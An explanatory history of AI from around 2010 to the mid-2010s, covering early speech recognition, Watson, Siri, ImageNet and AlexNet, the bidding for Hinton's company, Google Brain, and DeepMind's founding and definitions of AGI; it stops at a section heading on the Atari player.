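# From barely working AI to frontier models: how the race toward AGI started

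## What AI could and could not do around 2010

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding speech, translating a sentence or recognizing a face. Around 2010, almost every AI system in use was narrow, meaning it was built for one task or a small family of tasks and was useless for anything else. These systems worked on different principles from today's and often worked poorly. Few researchers publicly discussed the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. By the early 2020s, a handful of developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were spending billions of dollars on general-purpose models and racing one another toward AGI.

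### How the systems worked

A program that recognizes speech or faces has to turn raw data (a sound wave, a grid of colored dots) into a label such as a word or a name. In 2010, engineers usually worked out by hand which measurements of the data mattered, and called these features. A fairly simple program then turned the features into an answer, using either rules that people had written or a classifier, a formula that a computer had fitted to examples with known answers.

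*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how speech recognition followed this pattern. The system cut a recording into short slices and reduced each slice to a few numbers. Engineers had chosen these numbers to discard most of the sound and keep what helps to tell one speech sound from another. One system for telephone calls started with 13 numbers per slice and had 39 after further processing. A statistical model then scored how well each slice matched each of 9,304 small fragments of speech. Other models strung the fragments together in time and favored sequences of words that people actually use. Such a system learned a great deal, but only after people had decided what information it would learn from.

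Computer vision worked similarly. Johnson's (2022) lecture timeline of the field includes SIFT (1999), a hand-designed method for describing small patches of an image, and the Viola–Jones face detector (2001) among the landmarks of the period before deep learning took over. A common last step was a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks the label with the highest total. Experts spent years designing good features, and those that worked for detecting faces did not help with recognizing vowels.

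### Neural networks, parameters and training

A neural network can learn its own features. It consists of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies every number that arrives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. With *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the incoming numbers, *w* for the weights and *b* for the bias, the typical unit in Hinton and colleagues' account computes

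x = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The curve squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1. If it were a straight line, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One network that Microsoft researchers trained on telephone speech had seven hidden layers (layers between input and output) and about 45 million parameters.

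Training usually starts from small random weights, so the first answers are worthless. A cost function, *C*, measures how far the network's output lies from the correct answer. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the amount by which the cost would change if that parameter rose slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent moves every parameter a small step downhill:

new w = w − ε × (∂C/∂w)

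Here ε sets the step size. The computer repeats this step on small batches of examples until the errors stop shrinking. Nobody specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should detect. A network with millions of parameters may fit chance features of its training examples, so researchers judge it on examples held back from training.

A set of held-back problems becomes a benchmark when many groups use it with the same scoring. The main benchmark in speech recognition was Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations.

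The cost of all this arithmetic has its own unit, the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A layer of 2,048 units that takes input from 2,048 others has about 4.2 million weights, and each weight costs one multiplication and one addition, so a single example uses about 8.4 million FLOP in that layer. Computing the gradient costs roughly twice as much again. The sum over all layers and all examples is the training compute. (The similar-looking FLOPS, with a capital S, measures a computer's speed in operations per second.)

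### What “barely working” means

Whether AI barely worked around 2010 depends on how we measure it. A benchmark score measures how often a system is right on a fixed test. Reliability in ordinary use is how often the system does what a person wanted, given street noise, odd phrasing and requests that its designers never foresaw. Economic value is what the results, mistakes included, are worth to the people who use them or pay for them. Systems do well on one of these measures and poorly on another more often than one might expect.

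The best measurements of AI from this period are for speech recognition. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates of 43% for a strong system in 1995 on Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls, and 15.2% for IBM's winning entry in a 2004 government evaluation. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) describes a plateau of around 15% from the mid-2000s. Estimates of the human error rate on such calls range from about 4% to 5.9%, depending on how carefully the transcribers work, so the best systems made roughly three or four times as many mistakes as people.

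The 15% came from elaborate competition systems. Simpler systems did worse, and results varied greatly with the material. Hinton and colleagues collected the word error rates below. The older method is the hand-designed pipeline, and the deep network replaces the part that scores slices of sound.

| Material | Older method | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations, 2003 test | 27.4% | 18.5% |
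| Telephone conversations, 2000 test | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| Google Voice Input (spoken searches and dictation) | about 16% | 12.3% |
| English broadcast news | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube videos | 52.3% | 47.6% |

*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported the fall from 27.4% to 18.5%, an early sign that the plateau would not last. For a user in 2010, though, the older column is the relevant one. At a word error rate of 16%, a ten-word sentence would be transcribed perfectly less than one time in five if errors were independent. Real errors cluster and spoken searches are short, so the older method did better than that in practice, but it still got only 63.8% of spoken queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine entirely right.

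#### Watson

The strongest counterexample to the claim that AI barely worked is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson worked. It analyzed a clue, searched a stored library, since it had no web access during play, and drew up several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter cut these to about a hundred. Watson then looked for passages supporting each remaining candidate, and more than 50 separate programs scored the evidence. For the clue “He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974,” Watson found the sentence “Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974.” Programs that counted matching words scored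 Ford and Nixon about equally. A program that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher, because the clue describes the person who received the pardon. A model trained on old questions then combined the scores into one estimate of confidence, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if the estimate was high enough.

By 2010, IBM's Watson could attempt 70% of Jeopardy! clues and get about 85% of those right, which put it in the range of human winners. IBM's previous question-answering system, one of the better ones of its day, got 13% right when it attempted every clue. About 20 researchers spent three years building Watson, which ran on 2,500 processor cores.

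Watson won under rules that left out clues with pictures or sound and clues that need spoken instructions from the host, as IBM and the show's producers had agreed. It could also press the buzzer in as little as 10 milliseconds, and in the second round it got in first on 24 of 30 clues, although Jennings and Rutter did not call this unfair. When asked for a US city whose airports are named after a World War II hero and a World War II battle, it answered Toronto, with very low confidence. More tellingly, Watson's design was flexible, but people had to adapt it to new tasks. On a standard research benchmark for question answering, its software at first got about 35% right. It got more than 60% after engineers had spent a few weeks adding components for that benchmark and retraining the ranking.

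Watson's success on a quiz show turned out to be poor evidence of its value in medicine. IBM went on to sell Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an article by the health news outlet STAT published in Scientific American, reported that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted the product three years after sales began. Its recommendations came entirely from doctors at one New York hospital, who entered by hand how each kind of patient should be treated. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $60 million on a separate Watson project and then shelved it, partly because of mismanagement. Some doctors in India and Southeast Asia did say that Watson for Oncology saved them time.

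#### Siri

Apple (2011) introduced Siri in October as an assistant that “helps you get things done just by asking,” and released it as a beta, or unfinished, version. *Speech Is a Key Component of iPhone 4S* (Klie, 2011) explains that Siri used voice technology from its own developers and from the speech company Nuance, then chose an app according to the type of request. The AI developer Ben Goertzel had tried a version from before Apple bought the company behind it. *Apple intros new Siri ‘personal assistant’ for iPhone 4S* (The Kurzweil Library, 2011) reports that he judged it potentially very useful for a very limited set of functions, a description that also fits narrow AI in general.

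Gene Munster, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, tested Siri independently with 1,600 questions, half of them asked on busy streets in Minneapolis. Fortune's *Minneapolis street test* (2012) reported that Siri made out 83% of the questions on the street and answered 62% correctly, compared with 89% and 68% in a quiet room. Many failures had nothing to do with noise. When asked where Elvis is buried, Siri searched for a person named Elvis Buried. Siri scored 77% in a quiet-room retest that December, but Fortune's *In Piper Jaffray re-test, Siri raises her grade* (2012) noted that Munster had meanwhile raised the June score from 68% to 76% without explanation. Since 68 is 76% of 89, the revised score may count only the questions that Siri had made out, in which case Siri had hardly improved in six months.

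#### Translation, spam filters and web search

Google's translation service used statistics from documents that people had already translated to learn which phrases in one language tend to match which phrases in another, and then assembled the most likely sentence. The output was often clumsy, but even a rough translation is useful to someone who cannot read the original. Google (2012) reported more than 200 million monthly users and 64 languages, and Franz Och, a research scientist at the company, said the service translated about a million books' worth of text a day (CBS News, *Google Translate reports 200 million monthly users*). These are the company's own figures, and they measure use rather than quality.

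Spam filtering was an easier problem. A typical filter learned which words and senders indicated spam from messages that users had marked as junk. It then added up the evidence for each new message and moved suspicious ones to a separate folder. The method was simple, but email would have been nearly unusable without it.

Web search is a less pure example, because much of a search engine was ordinary engineering. But ranking pages by their likely relevance is a task of the same kind, and Google had built one of the world's most profitable companies on it. In Munster's test, typed Google searches produced a correct reply 86% of the time. Search Engine Land's *Piper Jaffray “Street Test” Of Google vs. Siri Misses The Point* (2012) called the comparison with Siri “apples to oranges.” The objection was partly fair, because Google did not have to recognize speech and Siri took 60% of its answers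 from Google.

The valuable systems seem to differ from the disappointing ones in how much their mistakes matter. A person searching the web gets a page of results and can skip the bad ones, and deleting a stray piece of junk mail takes a second. But a spoken assistant gives only one answer, and a wrong medical treatment can kill. "Barely working" is therefore a reasonable description of how AI around 2010 handled open-ended requests from ordinary people, but it is wrong as a judgment of AI's economic value.

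### One photograph

None of these systems understood much about the world, which troubled some of the people who worked on them. On October 22, 2012, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford University and later one of OpenAI's founding researchers, published a blog post about a picture. According to *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024), it shows President Barack Obama jokingly putting a toe on the scale while an aide, Marvin Nicholson, was weighing himself in a locker room at the University of Texas in August 2010.

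Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, describes a picture of a president pressing his toe on a scale while an aide weighs himself, and lists what a viewer must know to find it funny. Some of the people in the picture are reflections in mirrors. The object under the aide's feet is only a few white pixels, but his pose shows that it is a scale. A scale measures force, so the toe will raise the reading. The aide cares about his weight and cannot see the toe, so he is about to be confused. The men behind him can see it and are smiling because they expect his confusion. The scene is funnier because the person doing this is the president.

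Karpathy contrasted this with the benchmarks of the day, in which a program had to name the main object in an image or draw a box around it. There was also work on poses and actions, but he wrote that it was all “specific, disconnected, and only half works.” He thought the field lacked several things, including training data in a form from which a machine could learn, for example, how a scale works. He also suspected that a machine would need a body and years of experience in the world, along with some method of learning and inference that nobody had yet imagined. He doubted that much more data and a few more tricks with known learning algorithms would be enough. On the blog's index, he addressed the post to “those who like to think that AI is anywhere close.”

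This was one researcher's gloomy judgment, but it was specific enough to be proved wrong. Only weeks earlier, a neural network called AlexNet had won the ImageNet image-labeling contest, yet the post mentions ImageNet only as an example of how little the field was attempting. Much of the next decade's work depended on the proposition that Karpathy doubted.

### Ten events, 2010 to 2023

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London, with AGI as the company's goal.
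- **2012:** AlexNet, built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, wins the ImageNet contest.
- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory.
- **2017:** Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the network design on which most large language models rest.
- **2019:** OpenAI sets up a profit-making arm, and Microsoft invests $1 billion.
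- **2020:** OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** Google merges its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

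## Deep learning and the contest for its researchers, 2009 to 2015

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to learn features from raw data, so engineers no longer have to design those features. In a deep network for images, the first layer computes simple features from the pixels, and each later layer combines the features from the layer below. Training adjusts all the layers together. People still choose the number and size of the layers and supply the labeled examples.

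The idea was old by 2009. Its main difficulty lay in the middle of the network, where a change to one weight affects everything that the later layers compute. The standard solution is backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton, later a professor at the University of Toronto, popularized in 1986 with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, though others had found it earlier. It applies the chain rule of calculus. If a weight *w* affects the output *h* of some unit, and *h* affects the cost *C* through the layers above, then

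∂C/∂w = ∂C/∂h × ∂h/∂w

The computer finds the slopes for the last layer first, then uses them to find the slopes for the layer before it, and so on back to the input.

Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Yann LeCun, after a year with Hinton in Toronto, built networks that read handwritten digits well enough for banks to use them on checks. At one point they read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States. But the networks did badly on larger and more complicated images. By 2008 many researchers had switched to support vector machines, a family of classifiers with more elegant mathematics.

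### ImageNet and its contest

Fei-Fei Li, who became a professor at Princeton in January 2007, wanted photographs of nearly every kind of object that people encounter. She was not working on neural networks, but she had noticed with an earlier collection of 9,000 images that vision programs did better with more varied examples. She took her list of nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, and ended up with about 22,000 categories.

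Candidate pictures were easy to find on the web, but people had to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, did it in about two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures in the final set. Understanding AI, which draws on Li's memoir, reports that a mentor had told her she was taking the idea "way too far." When she presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, the organizers gave it a poster but no talk.

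To attract users, Li turned part of ImageNet into a yearly contest, starting in 2010. Each team received about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and its program then had to label other photographs without knowing the answers. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain the scoring. (Karpathy was one of the colleagues.) Each photograph has a single correct label even if it shows several objects, so a program may make five guesses:

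top-5 error = photographs whose correct label is not among the five guesses ÷ all photographs

Five random guesses would give an error of 99.5%, which is exactly what one entry scored in 2014.

A team from NEC and two American universities won in 2010 with an error rate of 28.2%, and Xerox's European laboratory won in 2011 with 25.8%. Both teams fed hand-designed features into support vector machines. The improvement between the two years was small, and Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for the methods of the day.

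### How AlexNet worked

In 2012 Hinton's group entered the first deep neural network in the history of the ImageNet contest, now known as AlexNet after his student Alex Krizhevsky. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, gives much of the credit for starting the project to another student, Ilya Sutskever, who believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data. In 2011 Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky, who was unusually good at making code run fast on graphics chips, to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

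The computer had two graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU does many small calculations at once. Video games need this to draw a scene, and it also suits multiplying thousands of inputs by thousands of weights. CUDA, a programming system that the chip company Nvidia had announced in 2006, let people use GPUs for work other than graphics.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet, a network with 650,000 units and about 60 million parameters in eight layers, the first five of them convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the image. Units at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter, so a pattern the network learns to detect in one corner can be detected everywhere else. A filter in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colors, which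 requires 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. A unit that took input from the whole image, 224 × 224 pixels in three colors, would need 150,528 weights.

The first layer had 96 of these filters. After training, they responded to edges at various angles and to blobs of color. Engineers had been designing similar features by hand for years, but the network learned these during training.

In the last three layers, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. These layers hold nearly all the parameters. The connections between the sixth and seventh layers alone number 4,096 × 4,096, or almost 17 million. The eighth layer produces 1,000 numbers, which a formula called softmax turns into probabilities that add up to 1. According to the paper, each convolutional layer holds no more than 1% of the parameters, yet removing any of the middle ones raised the error rate of the network's first guesses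 by about two percentage points. This is decent evidence that the network's depth mattered as well as its size.

#### ReLU units and dropout

Krizhevsky and his co-authors considered the choice of unit their most important change. The curve in older units flattens at both ends, and where its slope is close to zero, gradient descent barely changes the weights. AlexNet instead used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

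output = max(0, x)

A ReLU leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Its slope is 1 for every positive total. In a trial, a smaller network of four layers reached a training error of 25% six times faster with ReLUs than with a common older type of unit.

Overfitting was the other big problem. A choice among 1,000 labels carries about 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues enlarged the training set by cutting random 224 × 224 pixel squares out of the 256 × 256 pixel images and adding their mirror images. This multiplied the number of training images by 2,048, although the copies were very similar.

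They also used dropout, a new technique from Hinton's group. For each training example, dropout randomly set the output of each unit in two of the fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half. A unit therefore could not depend on any particular other unit and had to learn features that were useful in many combinations. After training, the network used all the units in those layers and halved their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

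#### Training compute

Training took five to six days and 90 passes through the images on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, a model made for gamers. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so Krizhevsky put half of it on each and had the cards exchange results only at certain layers.

These details allow two estimates of the training compute, both of which OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* works out. One counts the arithmetic. A single image requires about 0.75 billion multiplications. The matching additions double that number, and computing the gradient triples the result:

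1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The other estimate starts from the hardware. Each card could perform at most 1.58 trillion operations per second, and OpenAI assumes that training used about a third of this capacity:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² per second × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The close agreement is partly luck, since OpenAI expects its estimates to be right only within a factor of two or three.

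#### The result

AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, scored 26.2%. The 15.3% slightly understates the network's error, because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which Krizhevsky had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. Five networks trained only on the contest's photographs scored 16.4% together, and a single network scored 18.2%. Toronto would still have won by eight percentage points with the single network. But AlexNet was far from reliable. On the team's validation images, the seven networks' combined first guess was wrong 36.7% of the time.

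### Did this one result change the field?

Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence in October 2012, and LeCun stood up afterward and called it "an unequivocal turning point." Many veterans of computer vision were unconvinced, but not for long. Hsu writes that almost none of the field's leading papers used neural networks before AlexNet and that almost all of them did afterward. In 2013 the ImageNet contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The following record, drawn from Russakovsky and colleagues and from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), covers teams that used only the contest's own data.

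| Year | Winner | Features | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Learned | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | Learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | Learned | 3.57% |

The organizers changed some of the categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the first three rows are only roughly comparable.

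ResNet was accurate because it was much deeper than earlier networks. Its shortcuts added the input of a group of layers to the group's output, which made it possible to train networks of about 150 layers. By OpenAI's method of counting operations, the compute for one such network was about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 20 times as much as for AlexNet.

ResNet was also the first winner with a lower error rate than a trained person's, which is about 5%. This was a narrower achievement than the "superhuman performance" some people called it, because the categories include many dog breeds, which a network can learn from examples and most people have never learned. Karpathy had also thought in 2012 that tasks like naming the main object in a photograph were too modest, and none of these networks could have explained why the men in his picture were smiling.

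The gains also came from more efficient algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. Part of that reduction is because Krizhevsky trained AlexNet for longer than necessary, and the factor would be 30 if the original run had been shorter. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend toward denser chips, would have made the same calculations 11 times cheaper over those years.

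#### Earlier successes

Deep learning had worked in speech recognition before AlexNet's success in image recognition in 2012. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network for speech recognition, and the quality of the results surprised him. He told an audience of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards and then asked the company for a free one, but it refused. In 2011 Seide and colleagues reported about a third fewer word errors on telephone conversations. That was close to AlexNet's proportional improvement the following year, when the version trained only on contest data had an error rate 37% lower than the runner-up's.

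Neural networks on GPUs had already won image contests. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and others built in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four of them. Schmidhuber has complained for years that popular histories credit Hinton, LeCun and their colleagues with things that others, including his own group, did earlier. He has a good case on the order of events. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite Cireşan's work and call their own design "somewhat similar" to it, and AlexNet's architecture differed little from that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The main change was an increase from 60,000 parameters to 60 million. But DanNet won on much smaller collections of images, and as Hsu notes, its victories had little effect on the field.

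AlexNet does not stand out in records of training compute either. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) gathered estimates for 123 notable systems and found that the compute for a typical system doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months from then on. They saw no sudden jump at the transition, and their results barely changed when they moved its date from 2010 to 2012. OpenAI had earlier placed the transition around 2012, with a doubling time of 3.4 months afterward, but it had data on far fewer systems.

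AlexNet may have mattered more than the speech results because it came second. One success could have been a peculiarity of speech, but a similar improvement on photographs, from much the same method, suggested that deep learning might work on almost anything for which people could collect enough examples. AlexNet's creators wrote that their experiments suggested results would improve “simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets,” which is nearly the opposite of what Karpathy wrote the same month.

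### The auction of a three-person company

In 2012 Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company called DNNresearch, which had no product and no employees besides themselves. They auctioned it that December at Lake Tahoe during NeurIPS (then called NIPS), the main academic conference on neural networks. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which relies on the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, names the bidders as Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu had approached Hinton first. DeepMind, then a small London start-up, offered shares.

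Google won. Reports of the sale in March 2013 didn't include the price, which Understanding AI puts at $44 million, or nearly $15 million for each person in the company.

Hinton told the story at NeurIPS in December 2025, in a conversation with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. According to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, he said that the three had formed a company to get acquisition money rather than salary money, because "one's 10 times bigger than the other." Each new bid had to be at least a million dollars higher than the last, and slot machines were ringing downstairs during the auction. He also joked that the university had paid for Krizhevsky's GPUs but Krizhevsky's parents had paid for the electricity. Hinton was entertaining an audience 13 years after the events, so the details deserve some caution. But his reason for forming the company is believable, since there was little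 to buy except three people and their skills.

At the time, he gave a more dignified explanation in public. Global Venturing's *Google nets Toronto spin out* quotes him as saying he was excited to keep his research in Toronto and to help Google use deep learning “to make systems that help people.” The two accounts are compatible. Google had already given his group $600,000, and he did not leave the university. According to his University of Toronto biography, he worked half-time at Google from 2013 to 2023.

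Hinton had earlier offered to send an intern to Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry phone, to give it better speech recognition for free. The company, whose phones had keyboards, replied that it was not interested in speech recognition.

### Google Brain and its rivals

Hinton joined Google Brain, which Dean had started in 2011 with Greg Corrado, a researcher at the company, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor. It began as a part-time project within Google's laboratory for speculative ideas. In June 2012 the team announced a network that had learned to detect cats from unlabeled stills of YouTube videos. Training it had taken 16,000 processor cores. A few months later Krizhevsky won the ImageNet contest using two gaming graphics cards, which may help explain why Google thought his skills were worth so much.

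Dean's 1990 undergraduate thesis was about training neural networks on many processors at once. He now says he made “a huge mistake” by adding processors without also making the network bigger. Google Brain's informal motto became “bigger model, more data, more compute.” Hinton admits he did not fully absorb this lesson until 2014.

Facebook recruited LeCun in December 2013 to build its AI laboratory, and he kept his professorship at New York University. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. In May 2014 Baidu, which had missed out on Hinton, hired Ng to run its research. Tag1's *What the AI Insiders Knew* treats these moves as an early sign that something important was happening. They show at least that several of the world's richest technology companies had come to see a few dozen academics as scarce.

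### From universities to companies

Companies were already active in the field before Google began hiring academics. They had a part in five of the six winning ImageNet entries from 2010 to 2015, including the two before AlexNet. The exception was AlexNet itself, the University of Toronto's 2012 entry. Some researchers, including Hinton and LeCun, kept university positions after companies hired them.

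The change is much clearer in the scale of the systems companies could train. Sevilla and colleagues identify a separate group of very large systems that began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Large corporations trained these systems, presumably because they had the budgets. The trend line for this group begins at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 8,000 times AlexNet's training compute. That much computation would have taken more than 120 years on Krizhevsky's two graphics cards.

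Sevilla and colleagues concede that they chose the group's systems by intuition, so the dividing line is debatable. Smaller systems continued to grow at their old rate, and important ideas still came from modest experiments. But a doctoral student could no longer expect to match the largest systems with equipment from a computer shop. By the end of the decade OpenAI, which had benefited from this trend, was advising governments to consider more funding for academic AI research because some kinds of it were becoming so expensive.

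### What the companies wanted

The bidding for Hinton's company resembled a race in one way, since each firm wanted to get the researchers before a rival did, but the firms were competing for better products and the people who could build them. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013) explained the purchase by the value of deep learning for speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding. Google, Microsoft and Baidu already sold these technologies or gave them away with advertising, and a few percentage points of accuracy across hundreds of millions of users could easily repay $44 million.

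Neither the university's announcement nor Hinton's statement mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI). DeepMind was the only one of the four bidders whose declared purpose was AGI, and the only one that had to offer shares.

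## AGI as a company's goal: DeepMind, 2010 to 2016

DeepMind was founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, an old ambition with a fairly new name. Many of AI's founders in the 1950s had wanted machines with the full range of human intellectual abilities, but most of their successors worked on narrower problems. Mark Gubrud, who wrote about the military uses of new technologies, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. It caught on only after Shane Legg, a young AI researcher who would later co-found DeepMind, suggested it to the developer Ben Goertzel as the title for a book of essays, published in 2007.

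### Three definitions of AGI

Legg also wanted to measure general intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and other experts and reduced them to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula for the universal intelligence, Υ, of any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

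- **π** is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a maze. The set **E** contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
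- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

The environments have to be weighted somehow because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favored simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but few people would call that the intelligent answer.

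By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had very little intelligence. It earned a high reward in one environment, which has a tiny weight because it is complex, and did badly everywhere else. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards in which situations would score higher, because it would do better than acting at random in many simple environments.

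The formula works better as a definition than as a test. No program can compute K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate it. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that turning the formula into a practical test is not straightforward. The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The formula gives the most weight to environments with the shortest descriptions, and these may not be the problems people most want to solve.

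A less mathematical approach is to compare machines with people. In the conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He argued that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, so we can't be sure a machine is fully general until it matches everything the brain can do. As a test, he suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

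OpenAI chose an economic test. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

A machine can be AGI by one of these definitions and not by another. A system that did most paid jobs better than people, but never arrived at general relativity from the physics of 1910, would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by Hassabis's. Legg and Hutter's formula would give it a score but wouldn't show whether it was AGI, because the formula has no threshold above which intelligence counts as general.

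### A business plan in two steps

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist who studied memory and imagination. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced, Hassabis recalled that people were "quite confused" by the plan he took to venture capitalists. The plan was to solve intelligence, by which he meant building AGI, and then use it to solve everything else.

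Their confusion is understandable, since most AI researchers avoided AGI at the time. Hassabis also found little funding in London except from a few wealthy individuals, according to Digitopoly's *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the American investor Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel backed the company through his firm, Founders Fund. According to LessWrong's *Book review* of the same history, DeepMind appealed to Thiel partly because it was so clearly contrarian. Hassabis remembers the early funding as "a couple of million dollars" and says the founders took no salary.

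### Learning to play Atari games

DeepMind's main method was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Unlike systems in the ImageNet contest, which trained on photographs labeled with the right answer, a system learning a video game gets only a score, and a point may depend on something it did thousands of steps earlier. Games were still a convenient place to start, because they have clear objectives and a computer can play them repeatedly without causing harm.

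The one famous precedent was TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s that trained a small neural network through games against itself and reached the level of the best backgammon players. Attempts to do the same in chess and Go went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case.

DeepMind began with Pong, in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. Hassabis says that the system kept losing 21–0 for what felt like six months, though it may have been only two. The money was running out, and he wondered whether the company was 10 or 20 years too early. Then the system won a point, which might have been luck, and soon it was winning whole games.

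#### How the Atari player worked

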